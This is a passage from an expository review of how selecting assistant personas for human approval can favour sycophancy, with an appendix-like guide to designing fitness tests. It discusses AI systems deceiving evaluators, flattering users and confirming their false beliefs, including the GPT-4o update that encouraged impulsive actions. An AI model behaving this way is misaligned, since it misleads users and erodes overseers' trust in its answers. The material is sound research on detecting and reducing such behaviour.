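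*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment (2024)* explains mathematically why a few large errors matter so much. If the discrepancy between the measure and the goal follows a normal distribution, the correlation between the two weakens only very slowly as selection becomes stricter. If the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are less rare, the correlation can become negative, and further selection on the measure then harms the goal.

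*Take Goodhart Seriously (2025)* describes three regimes. In the benign one, the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy, so an extreme score usually reflects real quality and selection stays useful. As the discrepancy's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's, selection becomes useless (weak Goodhart) and then harmful (strong Goodhart).

Earlier proofs often assumed that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. That would be a poor assumption for approval, since confirming a user's mistake raises approval and lowers accuracy at the same time. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption and find that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both tails are light. These results apply only loosely to personas. Accuracy and approval rates are limited to between 0 and 1, so neither has a heavy tail in the strict sense, and the ten flatterers are only a finite approximation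 of one.

### Selection for capability and deception together

If offspring copy their parents exactly, mean fitness can't fall, because its change is proportional to the variance in fitness, which is never negative. Mutation removes this guarantee. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) asks what is needed to restore it when AI programs write their own successors. In this setting, people control only how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and fitness is defined as that allocation.

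Harris proves that mean fitness converges to the highest reachable value if fitness is bounded and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. Locked copies preserve the fitness the population has reached, even if most new designs are worse.

He next supposes that fitness is the sum of what a program gains from genuine capability and what it gains from deceiving human evaluators. Programs inherit the two independently, and any combination is possible. Under the same conditions, selection maximises both. For example, if capability can contribute at most 6 and deception at most 4, the highest possible fitness is 10. Once mean fitness reaches 9.9, deception must contribute at least 3.9 on average, because capability can't contribute more than 6. As mean fitness approaches 10, the average contributions of both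 approach their limits.

Anything that makes evaluators think a program is more useful than it is counts as deception here, even without an intention to deceive, and this would include flattery.

A persona search only partly meets these conditions. Approval rates are bounded, but an ordinary search has no locked copies, since it can reword any descendant later. Harris proves a weaker result for programs that have a probability of at least $\eta$ of producing a child as fit as themselves. Over the long run, the geometric mean of average fitness is at least $\eta$ times the reachable maximum. If 95 per cent of children are exact copies, this lower bound is 95 per cent of the maximum. In the example, deception would still have to contribute at least 3.5 on average over time.

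A bigger difference is that Harris's model treats the two traits as independent. A persona can't both correct and confirm a user's false claim in the same answer, so accuracy and agreement conflict whenever the user is wrong. This conflict is why accuracy fell in the four-persona example. Without it, Harris's theorem predicts a capable flatterer, perhaps one that solves a problem correctly when asked neutrally but gives in as soon as the user objects.

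As a remedy, Harris proposes basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. Programs could still find ways to score well without doing what the designers wanted, and he claims only that the change may reduce selection for deceiving human evaluators. Many useful qualities in an assistant, such as tact, have no such objective test. The model also omits communication and strategic interaction between programs, merging of their code, and adaptation by programs to what people do.

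### A simulation of imperfect tests

Harris's result concerns the long run. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulates populations of limited size with imperfect tests. The simulation uses no actual language models. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief is a pair of numbers, its signal (how well it does on a test) and its true value to the world. A model's chance of reproducing depends on the signals of the beliefs the test happens to probe. A belief counts as deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value is negative.

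If signal and value are both normally distributed around zero with correlation $\rho$, the starting share of deceptive beliefs is

$$R = \frac14 - \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$$

With no correlation, 25 per cent of beliefs are deceptive, since they occupy one of four equal quadrants. At a correlation of 0.8, about 10 per cent are still deceptive, so even with a good test, selection has plenty of them to act on from the start.

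In the simplest runs, with no correlation, the final share of deceptive beliefs averaged 34.7 per cent. Selection had removed beliefs with poor signals but kept both the good and the deceptive ones. With perfect correlation, no deceptive beliefs remained. The strength of selection made little difference, as the final deceptive share stayed between 19.0 and 21.4 per cent at every strength Eicher tried, presumably because a population without mutation can only copy the models it started with.

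Another set of runs drew beliefs from three clusters: benign, neutral and deceptive. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10 per cent of the beliefs at the start, the final share of deceptive beliefs was about 32 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 10 per cent is the size of one cluster, while the 32 per cent includes every belief with a positive signal and a negative value, whichever cluster it came from. The neutral cluster is centred on a true value of only 0.1, so unless it is very narrow, many of its beliefs meet this definition from the start. The true rise must therefore be smaller than the increase from 10 to 32 per cent, but the main text of the paper does not give the figure needed to calculate it.

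Mutation gave selection more variation to act on, and under strong selection it raised the final test score from 0.698 to 0.962. The average true value did not improve along with the score. In the runs with mutation, it fell slightly, from −0.058 under the weakest selection to −0.083 under the strongest.

Eicher also tried changing the tests during a run. Adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself, and true value fell by 0.060 compared with the baseline. Gradually raising the correlation between signal and value cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered the test score. Combining both changes with mutation worked best. The deceptive share fell by 8.7 percentage points and true value rose by 0.122, while the test score stayed about the same. Eicher concludes that all three measures improved significantly, but the paper's analysis shows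 no significant change in the test score.

Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are needed. Eicher also only simulated the better tests, by changing a parameter to raise the correlation, whereas a developer would have to find questions that raise it.

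## What experiments and deployed models show about agreement and approval

By the covariance argument, selecting for approval makes personas more sycophantic only if raters tend to prefer replies that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in 15,000 pairs of replies. The pairs came from an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and closeness to the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated how much each feature affected the choice:

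$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if both have the same amount. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much raters care about the feature, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply raters chose. The effect was small, and no single feature changed a reply's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful replies.

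Sharma and colleagues then used 266 common misconceptions to test whether Claude 2's preference model, which learns to predict which reply raters would choose, would favour agreement over correction. For each misconception, the sycophantic reply was the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts to agree with the user's mistake. The model rated this reply higher than a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. When the correction also explained the mistake, the model usually rated the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still rated the sycophantic reply higher 45 per cent of the time. Much of the 95 per cent figure therefore comes from comparing a polished reply with a minimal one.

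Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. They could not look anything up, and they were judging someone else's mistake, so the experiment does not show how people rate corrections of their own beliefs.

### Selecting replies without changing the model

Sharma and colleagues also tested selection separately from training. They sampled up to 32 replies to each prompt from one version of Claude 1.3 and kept the reply that Claude 2's preference model scored highest. The model writing the replies never changed, so any difference in sycophancy came from selection.

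Stronger selection on predicted approval reduced two kinds of sycophancy. The chosen replies shifted less towards an answer the user had suggested, and they repeated fewer of the user's errors, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet. The chosen replies were even less sycophantic when Sharma and colleagues used the same preference model but put a request for truthfulness at the start of the conversation being scored.

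A harder version used a model instructed to be sycophantic and sampled 4,096 replies for each misconception. On the hardest misconceptions, the preference model chose a sycophantic reply about 75 per cent of the time. An ideal judge that always prefers a truthful reply still chose a sycophantic one about 25 per cent of the time, presumably because none of the 4,096 replies was truthful. So in about 50 per cent of cases, the preference model chose a sycophantic reply even though a truthful one was available.

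When reinforcement learning adjusted its parameters to earn higher scores from the same preference model, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' errors and to slant its feedback towards their preferences. It was already somewhat sycophantic before this training. Selection had made repeated errors rarer, but that experiment also started from a different model and used different prompts.

### How strong the preference is

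A reply that agrees with a correct claim is not sycophantic, but the regression did not separate such agreement from sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separated them by first labelling each claim a user made as valid, invalid, contested and so on. A language model then rated the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model's judgement of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the human majority on 92 per cent of 299 test items.

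They applied this method to three collections of human choices. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, crowdworkers judge replies as if they had written the requests themselves. Chatbot Arena collects votes from the public on replies from different models. Community Alignment samples people in five countries and aims to capture diverse values.

| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin |
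|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

When two replies differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59 per cent of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 per cent of the time in Community Alignment. The first two margins look different because of the many ties.

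Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. This fits HH-RLHF better than Chatbot Arena. In Chatbot Arena, the margin was 14.2 points for valid factual claims but 23.4 for invalid claims about morals or relationships. For those invalid claims, it was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. Across all claims, preferred replies in Chatbot Arena were only slightly more likely to contain inappropriate agreement. Which people a developer asks, and how they are instructed, may therefore matter as much as any general human preference for agreement.

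A weak preference can still have a large effect in a search because selection repeats. Suppose two personas are equally common and one gives the more agreeable reply whenever they differ. If equally agreeable replies each win half the time, the more agreeable persona wins 54.3 per cent of its contests with the other, based on Chatbot Arena's figures. If each persona's offspring are proportional to its wins against the whole population, the more agreeable persona's share rises from 50 to about 70 per cent in ten generations and 93 per cent in thirty. With Community Alignment's figures, it reaches only 61 per cent after thirty. This calculation assumes that agreeableness itself wins the votes, rather than something that tends to accompany it.

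### Judges that reward supportiveness

The rubric a judge model follows can reward sycophancy without appearing to. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

They chose twenty values that seemed especially likely to have this effect. For each one, they trained one copy of a small Llama model with a judge that rewarded the value and another with a judge that rewarded its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of test conversations and the second in 36.9 per cent. The first group's rate was higher for all twenty values, and the gap was still growing when training stopped. Training with a neutral judge gave 37.9 per cent, so emphasising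 these values added only about two points. With twenty values chosen at random, the difference was positive for some values and negative for others.

A persona search using one of these judges would face the same pressure, but this experiment trained the model's parameters and had no population of personas.

### Agreement that comes before the ratings

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sycophancy rises sharply when training on preferences begins, as it should if ratings are the main cause. The study used three open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. A model first learns to imitate example replies, in supervised fine-tuning, and then learns to favour the better of two replies, in the preference stage.

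The table gives the change in sycophancy during the preference stage, in percentage points.

| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | −5.4 | +3.3 | −5.8 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 0.0 | +2.2 | +7.2 |
| Flatters or spares the user when giving advice | −2.4 | +4.0 | −0.8 |

Sycophancy rose in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, but the mean change across all nine was only 0.3 points. Earlier training had much larger effects. On the advice test, scores rose by 27 to 35 points from the end of pretraining to the end of supervised fine-tuning. The models became less likely to abandon correct answers over the same period, so earlier training did not raise every kind of sycophancy.

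Yang and colleagues also extracted a persona vector for sycophancy from each model. In all three model families, preferred replies in the training data pointed further along this vector than rejected ones, so the preference data favoured sycophancy by this measure. But the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many examples during supervised fine-tuning as during preference training, and the four datasets that pointed furthest along the vector all came from supervised fine-tuning. Datasets involving personas tended to point far along it.

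These results don't rule out human approval as a cause of agreeableness. Much of the fine-tuning data came from larger models that had already undergone preference training, so the small models could have inherited a tendency to agree by imitation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace this influence.

After its preference stage, OLMo 3 went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which reinforces answers that a program can check. Its agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points, to 93.5 per cent, one of the largest late increases. An objective reward therefore does not guarantee that a model will stop agreeing with users, at least on questions the reward does not cover.

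### Agreeable personas

The comparison of agreeable and disagreeable personas by Shah and colleagues is closer to a persona search, because it varied the persona and left the model unchanged. They wrote 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and gave them to thirteen models with between 0.6 and 20 billion parameters. Each model rated each character on 40 questionnaire items about agreeableness, then answered 4,950 prompts on 33 topics as that character. The user typically stated an opinion and asked for agreement.

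In nine models, more agreeable personas agreed with users more often, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.87. In the largest model tested, GPT-OSS 20B, they agreed less often, with a correlation of −0.48. A correlation measures how consistent a pattern is, not how large, and the models differed greatly in how much their personas varied. An increase of one standard deviation in a persona's agreeableness was associated with about 7 points more agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 1 point more in MiniCPM4 8B, and about 1.4 points less in GPT-OSS 20B.

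The size of the strongest effect is unclear from the paper. The abstract gives it as 2.33 standard deviations, and the introduction attributes that figure to SmolLM3 3B. But the results table lists an effect of 0.46 for SmolLM3 and a maximum of 1.28, for OLMo 3 7B.

The average persona was also less sycophantic than the plain assistant in the same nine models. Llama 3.1 8B's personas averaged 5 per cent agreement, compared with 36 per cent for its default assistant. Shah and colleagues suggest that giving a model a definite character may make it less likely to agree. The scoring could also explain some of the gap, since a program classified replies by matching keywords and might have missed agreement phrased in a character's own idiom.

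The test measures agreement with opinions, many of which have no right answer, so it cannot show that agreeable personas make more factual errors. It also doesn't isolate agreeableness, because a confrontational critic and an accommodating mediator differ in confidence, vocabulary and many other traits that could affect how often the model agrees.

Describing the user to a model can also increase agreement. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 points across fourteen models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The models were not rated or trained between the two conditions, so a persona can pass a test with anonymous users and then agree more with users it has information about.

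### Training a model to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, provide the best evidence that changing a model's manner can cause factual errors. They rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer, with more empathy, informality and validation, while trying to keep the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. The models learned by imitation, without anyone rating their replies.

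Warmth training raised error rates on all four sets of factual questions. The increases were 8.6 percentage points for medical knowledge, 8.4 for common falsehoods, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for trivia. The average increase, adjusted for model and task, was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is above this average and all four increases.

The gap between warm and original models grew to 11 points when users also stated a false belief, and to 11.9 when they expressed sadness. Warm models were therefore more sycophantic than the originals. But most of the accuracy loss appeared even when users stated no belief to agree with, so sycophancy can't explain all of it.

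Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- General ability held up on tests of academic knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.
- The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, which makes weakened safeguards an unlikely cause.
- Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
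- Training three of the models on cold, concise rewrites of the same conversations changed errors by anything from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall.

The last check is the most useful, because it shows that fine-tuning on these conversations did not itself cause the damage. The warm and cold rewrites could still differ in other ways, such as how directly they state facts. Ibrahim and colleagues also report that a similar trade-off may appear when a model is prompted to be warm, which would make the result relevant to searches over persona text.

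The errors resemble what breeders call a correlated response, a change in one trait that results from selecting for another. A search that rewarded warmth might therefore produce sycophancy even if its raters did not prefer agreement.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The company admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Free users had the earlier version back by 29 April, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after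 complaints about tone* (2025).

Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", according to a company explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. The new signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the buttons record immediate reactions, and OpenAI first said that the update had gone wrong because it gave such reactions too much weight. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the effect stronger, according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*.

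OpenAI's usual evaluations and small user tests showed no problem, but none specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but their instructions concerned tone and style and did not mention sycophancy, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* explains. In A/B tests, where some users receive the new version and others the old one, users responded well to the update, and OpenAI gave that more weight than the testers' doubts.

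Approval therefore influenced the model twice, first by shaping it through training and then by helping decide which of two finished versions to release. The second step is selection, though with only two candidates and one round. It was a poor check on the training, because a model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval.

The episode is weaker evidence about causes than a controlled experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once and the explanation comes from the company itself. OpenAI had reason to investigate carefully, since it needed to fix the problem, but its account alone cannot establish how much of the flattery came from the thumbs signal rather than the other changes.

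### Llama 4 and the public leaderboard

Before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, Meta compared several private variants by public vote on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Picking the variant that wins the most votes is one round of selection on approval.

The margins in the Chatbot Arena data are some reason to expect this kind of choice to favour agreement. We cannot tell from them whether it did so with Llama 4, because voters may have rewarded length, formatting or enthusiasm instead. To find out, someone would have to give the winning and losing variants the same false claims and count how often each agreed. The winner's rating also exaggerates its quality because it is the highest of several noisy scores.

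### Evolving arguments to persuade

A debate experiment that used evolutionary search in the full sense gives contrary evidence. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) evolved instructions for arguing. Two copies of a model read a story and defended opposite answers to a question about it. A judge model that had not seen the story read the debate and chose an answer.

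The search began with 35 prompts in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 generations, it discarded the weaker half of each family and had a language model write new prompts based on the survivors. Fitness was an Elo rating, the system used in chess, in which the chance of winning depends on the gap between two ratings:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

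A rating lead of 100 points always corresponds to winning about 64 per cent of contests. In one version of the search, a prompt gained rating by convincing the judge, whichever answer it defended. In the other, pairs of prompts gained rating together when the judge chose the correct answer.

Reedi and colleagues then compared accuracy on the questions used in the search with accuracy on new ones. A large drop suggests that the prompts had adapted to particular questions. The next table shows the drop for persuasion-selected prompts minus the drop for truth-selected prompts, so a negative number means that accuracy fell less with persuasion-selected prompts. The underlying figures come from Reedi's earlier thesis on the same experiment, *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*.

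| Questions in the search | 7-billion-parameter model | 32 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −13.9 | −1.8 | −9.7 |
| 5 | −7.4 | −1.9 | +3.7 |
| 10 | −5.8 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| 100 | −0.6 | +1.6 | −3.2 |

Persuasion did better in ten of the twelve conditions, and eight of the differences were statistically significant, according to the thesis. The biggest differences come from searches with only three questions. With 100 questions, which give a much steadier measurement, persuasion did better by 0.6 and 3.2 points in two models and worse by 1.6 points in the third. A smaller drop also doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, although Reedi and colleagues report that persuasion matched or exceeded truth on new questions.

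The two conditions differ in how prompts were rewarded as well as in their goal. Prompts were rewarded individually for persuasion but in pairs for truth, so a weak prompt in the truth condition could survive by having a good partner. The thesis also describes measuring win rates for persuasion and accuracy for truth, but elsewhere defines the drop in terms of accuracy for both. If it used win rates, the drop for persuasion would tend to be small automatically, because the same prompts compete against each other and each win for one is a loss for another.

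In one condition, prompts with higher persuasion ratings also led the judge to more correct answers on new questions, with a correlation of 0.89. A high correlation was easier to obtain because the set included a family called "Inept", whose best prompts were removed during the search to keep the family weak. In another run, the rationality family led for most of the search, but the deception family overtook it in the last two generations, so twenty generations may have been too few to show the long-term effect of selecting for persuasion.

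The result is compatible with the idea that approval favours sycophancy, because the judge in these debates had no opinion to flatter. Each debater also faced an opponent who had read the same story and could expose a false claim, whereas a user talking to one assistant usually has nobody to do this. The experiment suggests that selecting for persuasion can help a judge find the truth under those conditions, but it doesn't test what happens when a persona gains approval by agreeing.

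### Selection or training

Some agreement may have little to do with seeking approval. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four recent models, including Claude Opus 5, multiple-choice questions along with a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. They also followed a user's false belief about equally often whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer.

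One possible explanation for models' agreement with users is that they give too much weight to whatever information a conversation contains. Models that resisted users also resisted better evidence. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27 per cent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78 and 98 per cent of the time.

This counts against the idea that a model agrees to please whoever is watching. The habit could still have originated in approval, because a trait can spread by earning approval without the model tracking who will approve. The instructions in both conditions also said that only factual correctness would affect the score, which could have hidden an effect of the audience.

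There is strong evidence that training can produce sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues caused it by imitation alone, with a cold-trained model as a control, and Yang and colleagues found that much of it was already present before the preference stage. The evidence that selection on approval produces sycophancy is mostly indirect. Raters in two of three large datasets lean towards agreement, as they would need to for selection to have this effect, but in the cleanest test, selection reduced two kinds of sycophancy. None of these experiments bred assistant personas for users' approval over many generations and then measured how often the winners endorsed false claims.

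## Designing a fitness test that does not reward agreement

A developer who uses approval as a fitness score also needs to know how often each persona endorses false claims, and an accuracy test with only neutral questions may not show this. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four personas: objective, plain baseline, mildly sycophantic and strongly sycophantic. All four were about equally accurate on neutral exam questions, but when users suggested wrong answers or asked "Are you sure?", the objective persona switched to wrong answers least often and the strongly sycophantic one most often.

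### Asking each question three ways

The basic test asks the persona the same question three times, with the user holding the right view, the wrong view or no view. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses this design for problems about greatest common divisors and reports the three results separately. In the paper's training examples, the user's answer was always right. Earlier work had found that models trained on such examples also learn to confirm wrong answers.

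The figures in this table are invented. They show the accuracy of three personas on questions with two possible answers.

| Persona | No view | User right | User wrong | Average of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Deferential | 80% | 98% | 50% | 74% |
| Contrarian | 80% | 50% | 88% | 69% |

If every user in the test were mistaken, a contrarian persona would win, because rejecting the user's answer would sometimes save it from the same mistake. Including users who are right lowers its score when it rejects their answers. If there are two possible answers and users are right half the time, a persona gains nothing on average by following or opposing them, because their views carry no information. With four possible answers, users who are right half the time do better than chance, so leaning towards their views would be reasonable.

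The result also depends on which wrong view the test attributes to the user. Shapira and colleagues used a separate model to pick the most plausible wrong answer, then attributed that answer to the user. A wrong answer picked at random may be absurd and therefore easy to reject, which makes every persona look firmer than it is.

Questions of taste and judgement have no answer key, but a developer can still ask them in pairs and compare the answers. In one test, a user who likes an essay and a user who dislikes it each ask the persona to comment on it. In another, each party to a personal dispute gives the persona their side. A persona that tells both parties they are in the right has contradicted itself, whoever was to blame. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* includes tests of both kinds. After users said they liked a piece of work, the baseline persona became more positive about it roughly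 as often as the sycophantic personas did, which a test of facts alone would have missed.

The score should depend on the persona's verdict, not its wording. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) warns that tests which describe the user to the model can fail to separate sycophancy from personalisation. A persona can reasonably explain a diagnosis more simply to a child than to a doctor, but it should not change the diagnosis.

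### Cases in which the answer should change

A persona that never changes its mind would pass any test of resistance to pressure. The test therefore needs cases in which the persona is wrong and the user or a document supplies good evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured two rates:

$$R_{\text{yield}} = \frac{\text{correct answers abandoned under bare pressure}}{\text{correct first answers}}$$

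$$R_{\text{update}} = \frac{\text{wrong answers corrected after evidence}}{\text{wrong first answers}}$$

A good persona has a low yielding rate and a high updating rate. In four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, average yielding ranged from 17.1 to 73.6 per cent and average updating from 53.7 to 64.1 per cent. Updating fell to between 40.0 and 55.6 per cent when the same evidence came as the user's claim instead of a reference note. The models could therefore accept a user's bare assertions too often and their evidence too rarely.

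Ma and colleagues then trained the models to keep correct answers under pressure. This reduced yielding on all four sets of questions in three of the models, but by the paper's count updating also got worse in nine of those twelve cases. In one of them, yielding fell by 32.9 percentage points and updating by 48.9 to 53.7 points, depending on how the evidence was presented. Training for both goals together reduced the conflict but did not remove it. A persona search that rewarded only resistance could go wrong in the same way, since a rewording could easily add "never back down".

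Instructions against sycophancy can also have unintended effects. In *SWAY* (2026), one such instruction made Llama agree with users more, while Claude Haiku and Claude Opus overcorrected and disagreed with users more.

Bare pushback can even help, because a model that looks again sometimes finds its own mistake. Yang and colleagues call a change from right to wrong under pressure "regressive" and a change from wrong to right "progressive". Suppose a persona first answers a share $p$ of questions correctly, then abandons a share $c$ of its correct answers and corrects a share $r$ of its wrong ones. Pushback lowers its accuracy only if

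$$p\,c > (1-p)\,r$$

With $p = 0.8$, $c = 0.1$ and $r = 0.3$, the persona loses 8 points and gains 6. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) recommends reporting both rates and checking the break-even condition before calling pushback harmful. It also found that when a model has no room to finish its reasoning, suppressing harmful changes suppresses helpful ones as well. With enough room, harmful changes can be suppressed separately, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. A developer who caps reply length to save money may therefore be unable to select against harmful changes without also selecting against helpful ones.

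*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) combines pressure and evidence in a single message. The user presses for one answer, while the accompanying information supports another. A persona that keeps its original answer is being stubborn, one that adopts the user's answer is following pressure, and one that adopts the answer the information supports is updating.

A fitness test should count a persona's move from the correct answer to "uncertain" separately from a move to the user's wrong answer. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) does this by letting models answer yes, no or uncertain. If a test counted only moves to the user's wrong answer, a persona could score perfectly by becoming uncertain whenever a user objected.

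### Several turns and several kinds of pressure

*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways users can press a model for a wrong answer. It tested five models that reason about images, using only the questions each model had answered correctly without pressure. The pressure came either with the question or in the message after the model's first answer. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer, averaged over all five.

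| Kind of pressure | With the question | In the next message |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement of the wrong answer | 57.9% | 51.7% |
| Claim of authority | 45.1% | 34.8% |
| Claim that other people agree | 39.8% | 41.3% |
| Statement of the user's belief | 30.2% | 32.6% |
| Expression of strong conviction | 24.0% | 23.8% |

The plainest form worked best. Authority was more effective than social pressure when it came with the question, but less effective once the model had answered. Timing also changed how the models compared. Grok 4.2 gave in 36.9 per cent of the time when the pressure came with the question and 10.8 per cent when it came after the answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 40.1 to 51.2 per cent. A test that applied pressure only with the question would have rated these two models about equal.

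Islam and colleagues reworded each kind of pressure three times and repeated part of the experiment. Results varied about twice as much between kinds of pressure as between wordings of the same kind. The plain statement and the claim of authority remained clearly stronger than the rest, but the order of the weaker kinds was partly unresolved. A fitness test therefore needs several wordings of each kind of pressure. Results also depended on the subject. When the pressure came with the question, the models' reasoning gave way in 63.6 per cent of cases about pathology images and 15.9 per cent of those about racial stereotypes.

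None of the five kinds supplies an argument. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tried three ways of presenting a wrong suggestion. The most damaging cut performance by 34 per cent, compared with 11 and 7 per cent for the other two, and was apparently the one that backed the suggestion with reasons written by a model. The fitness test should score responses to bad arguments separately, because a persona that listens to reasons will sometimes accept a poor one, which is a different fault from giving in to a bare assertion.

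Some tests last much longer, such as *SPINE* (2026), which runs for up to 25 turns and writes each challenge in response to the model's last reply. *FIGS* (2026) criticises this as near-continuous cross-examination and instead applies adaptive pressure within more realistic conversations. It also scores unwarranted agreement separately from genuine empathy. According to *FIGS*, the earlier benchmark ELEPHANT counts acknowledging a user's feelings towards sycophancy, so it can penalise appropriate warmth. A search that used such a score would tend to select for cold personas.

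Personas may also give in for different apparent reasons. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) wrote prompts for three modes of sycophancy, driven by warmth, approval-seeking and conflict avoidance, and gave each to the model Gemma-2 in 948 social situations. A judge model that saw only the text identified the mode in 57.8 per cent of cases, with 72.0 per cent for approval-seeking but only 18.7 per cent for conflict avoidance. Gemma-2's activations separated all three modes perfectly.

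Different system prompts should leave different traces in the activations, so the separation is not very surprising. Jain and colleagues also induced the modes using situations without a persona prompt, and a classifier still identified the modes with 96.7 per cent accuracy, though it may partly have recognised the situations themselves. They expected group pressure to trigger the warm mode, flattery and appeals to status to trigger approval-seeking, and the risk of a quarrel to trigger conflict avoidance. Whatever the activations show, a test in which every user is angry could miss a persona that gives in only to compliments.

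Combining two views, five kinds of pressure and three wordings gives 30 versions of a question, and the neutral version makes 31. A hundred questions would need 3,100 conversations per persona, and a search that tried 1,000 personas would need 3.1 million. The search can use fewer conversations by testing each generation on a fresh random sample of versions and running the full set only on the finalists. All personas in a generation should get the same sample, so that none scores higher just because its cases were easier.

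### Weighted sums, floors and Pareto selection

The developer now has several scores and needs a rule for deciding which personas reproduce. Different rules can select different personas from the four in the earlier example. Their accuracies are 0.90, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, and their approval rates are 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80.

A weighted sum adds the two scores after multiplying each by its importance. If approval has weight $w$ and accuracy has weight $1-w$, the totals are

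$$A = 0.90 - 0.40w, \quad B = 0.85 - 0.25w, \quad C = 0.75 - 0.05w, \quad D = 0.65 + 0.15w$$

A wins if $w$ is below one third, B wins between one third and one half, and D wins above one half. At exactly one half, B, C and D tie at 0.725. C never wins alone, because its scores lie exactly halfway between those of B and D. A tiny change in $w$ around one half can therefore switch the winner from B, a fairly accurate persona, to D, the worst flatterer.

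The effect of the weights also depends on the units. If users rated answers from 1 to 5, the differences in approval would be four times as large, and D would win if $w$ exceeded 0.2. A developer who gave approval a quarter of the weight, intending to favour accuracy, would then select D, the flatterer.

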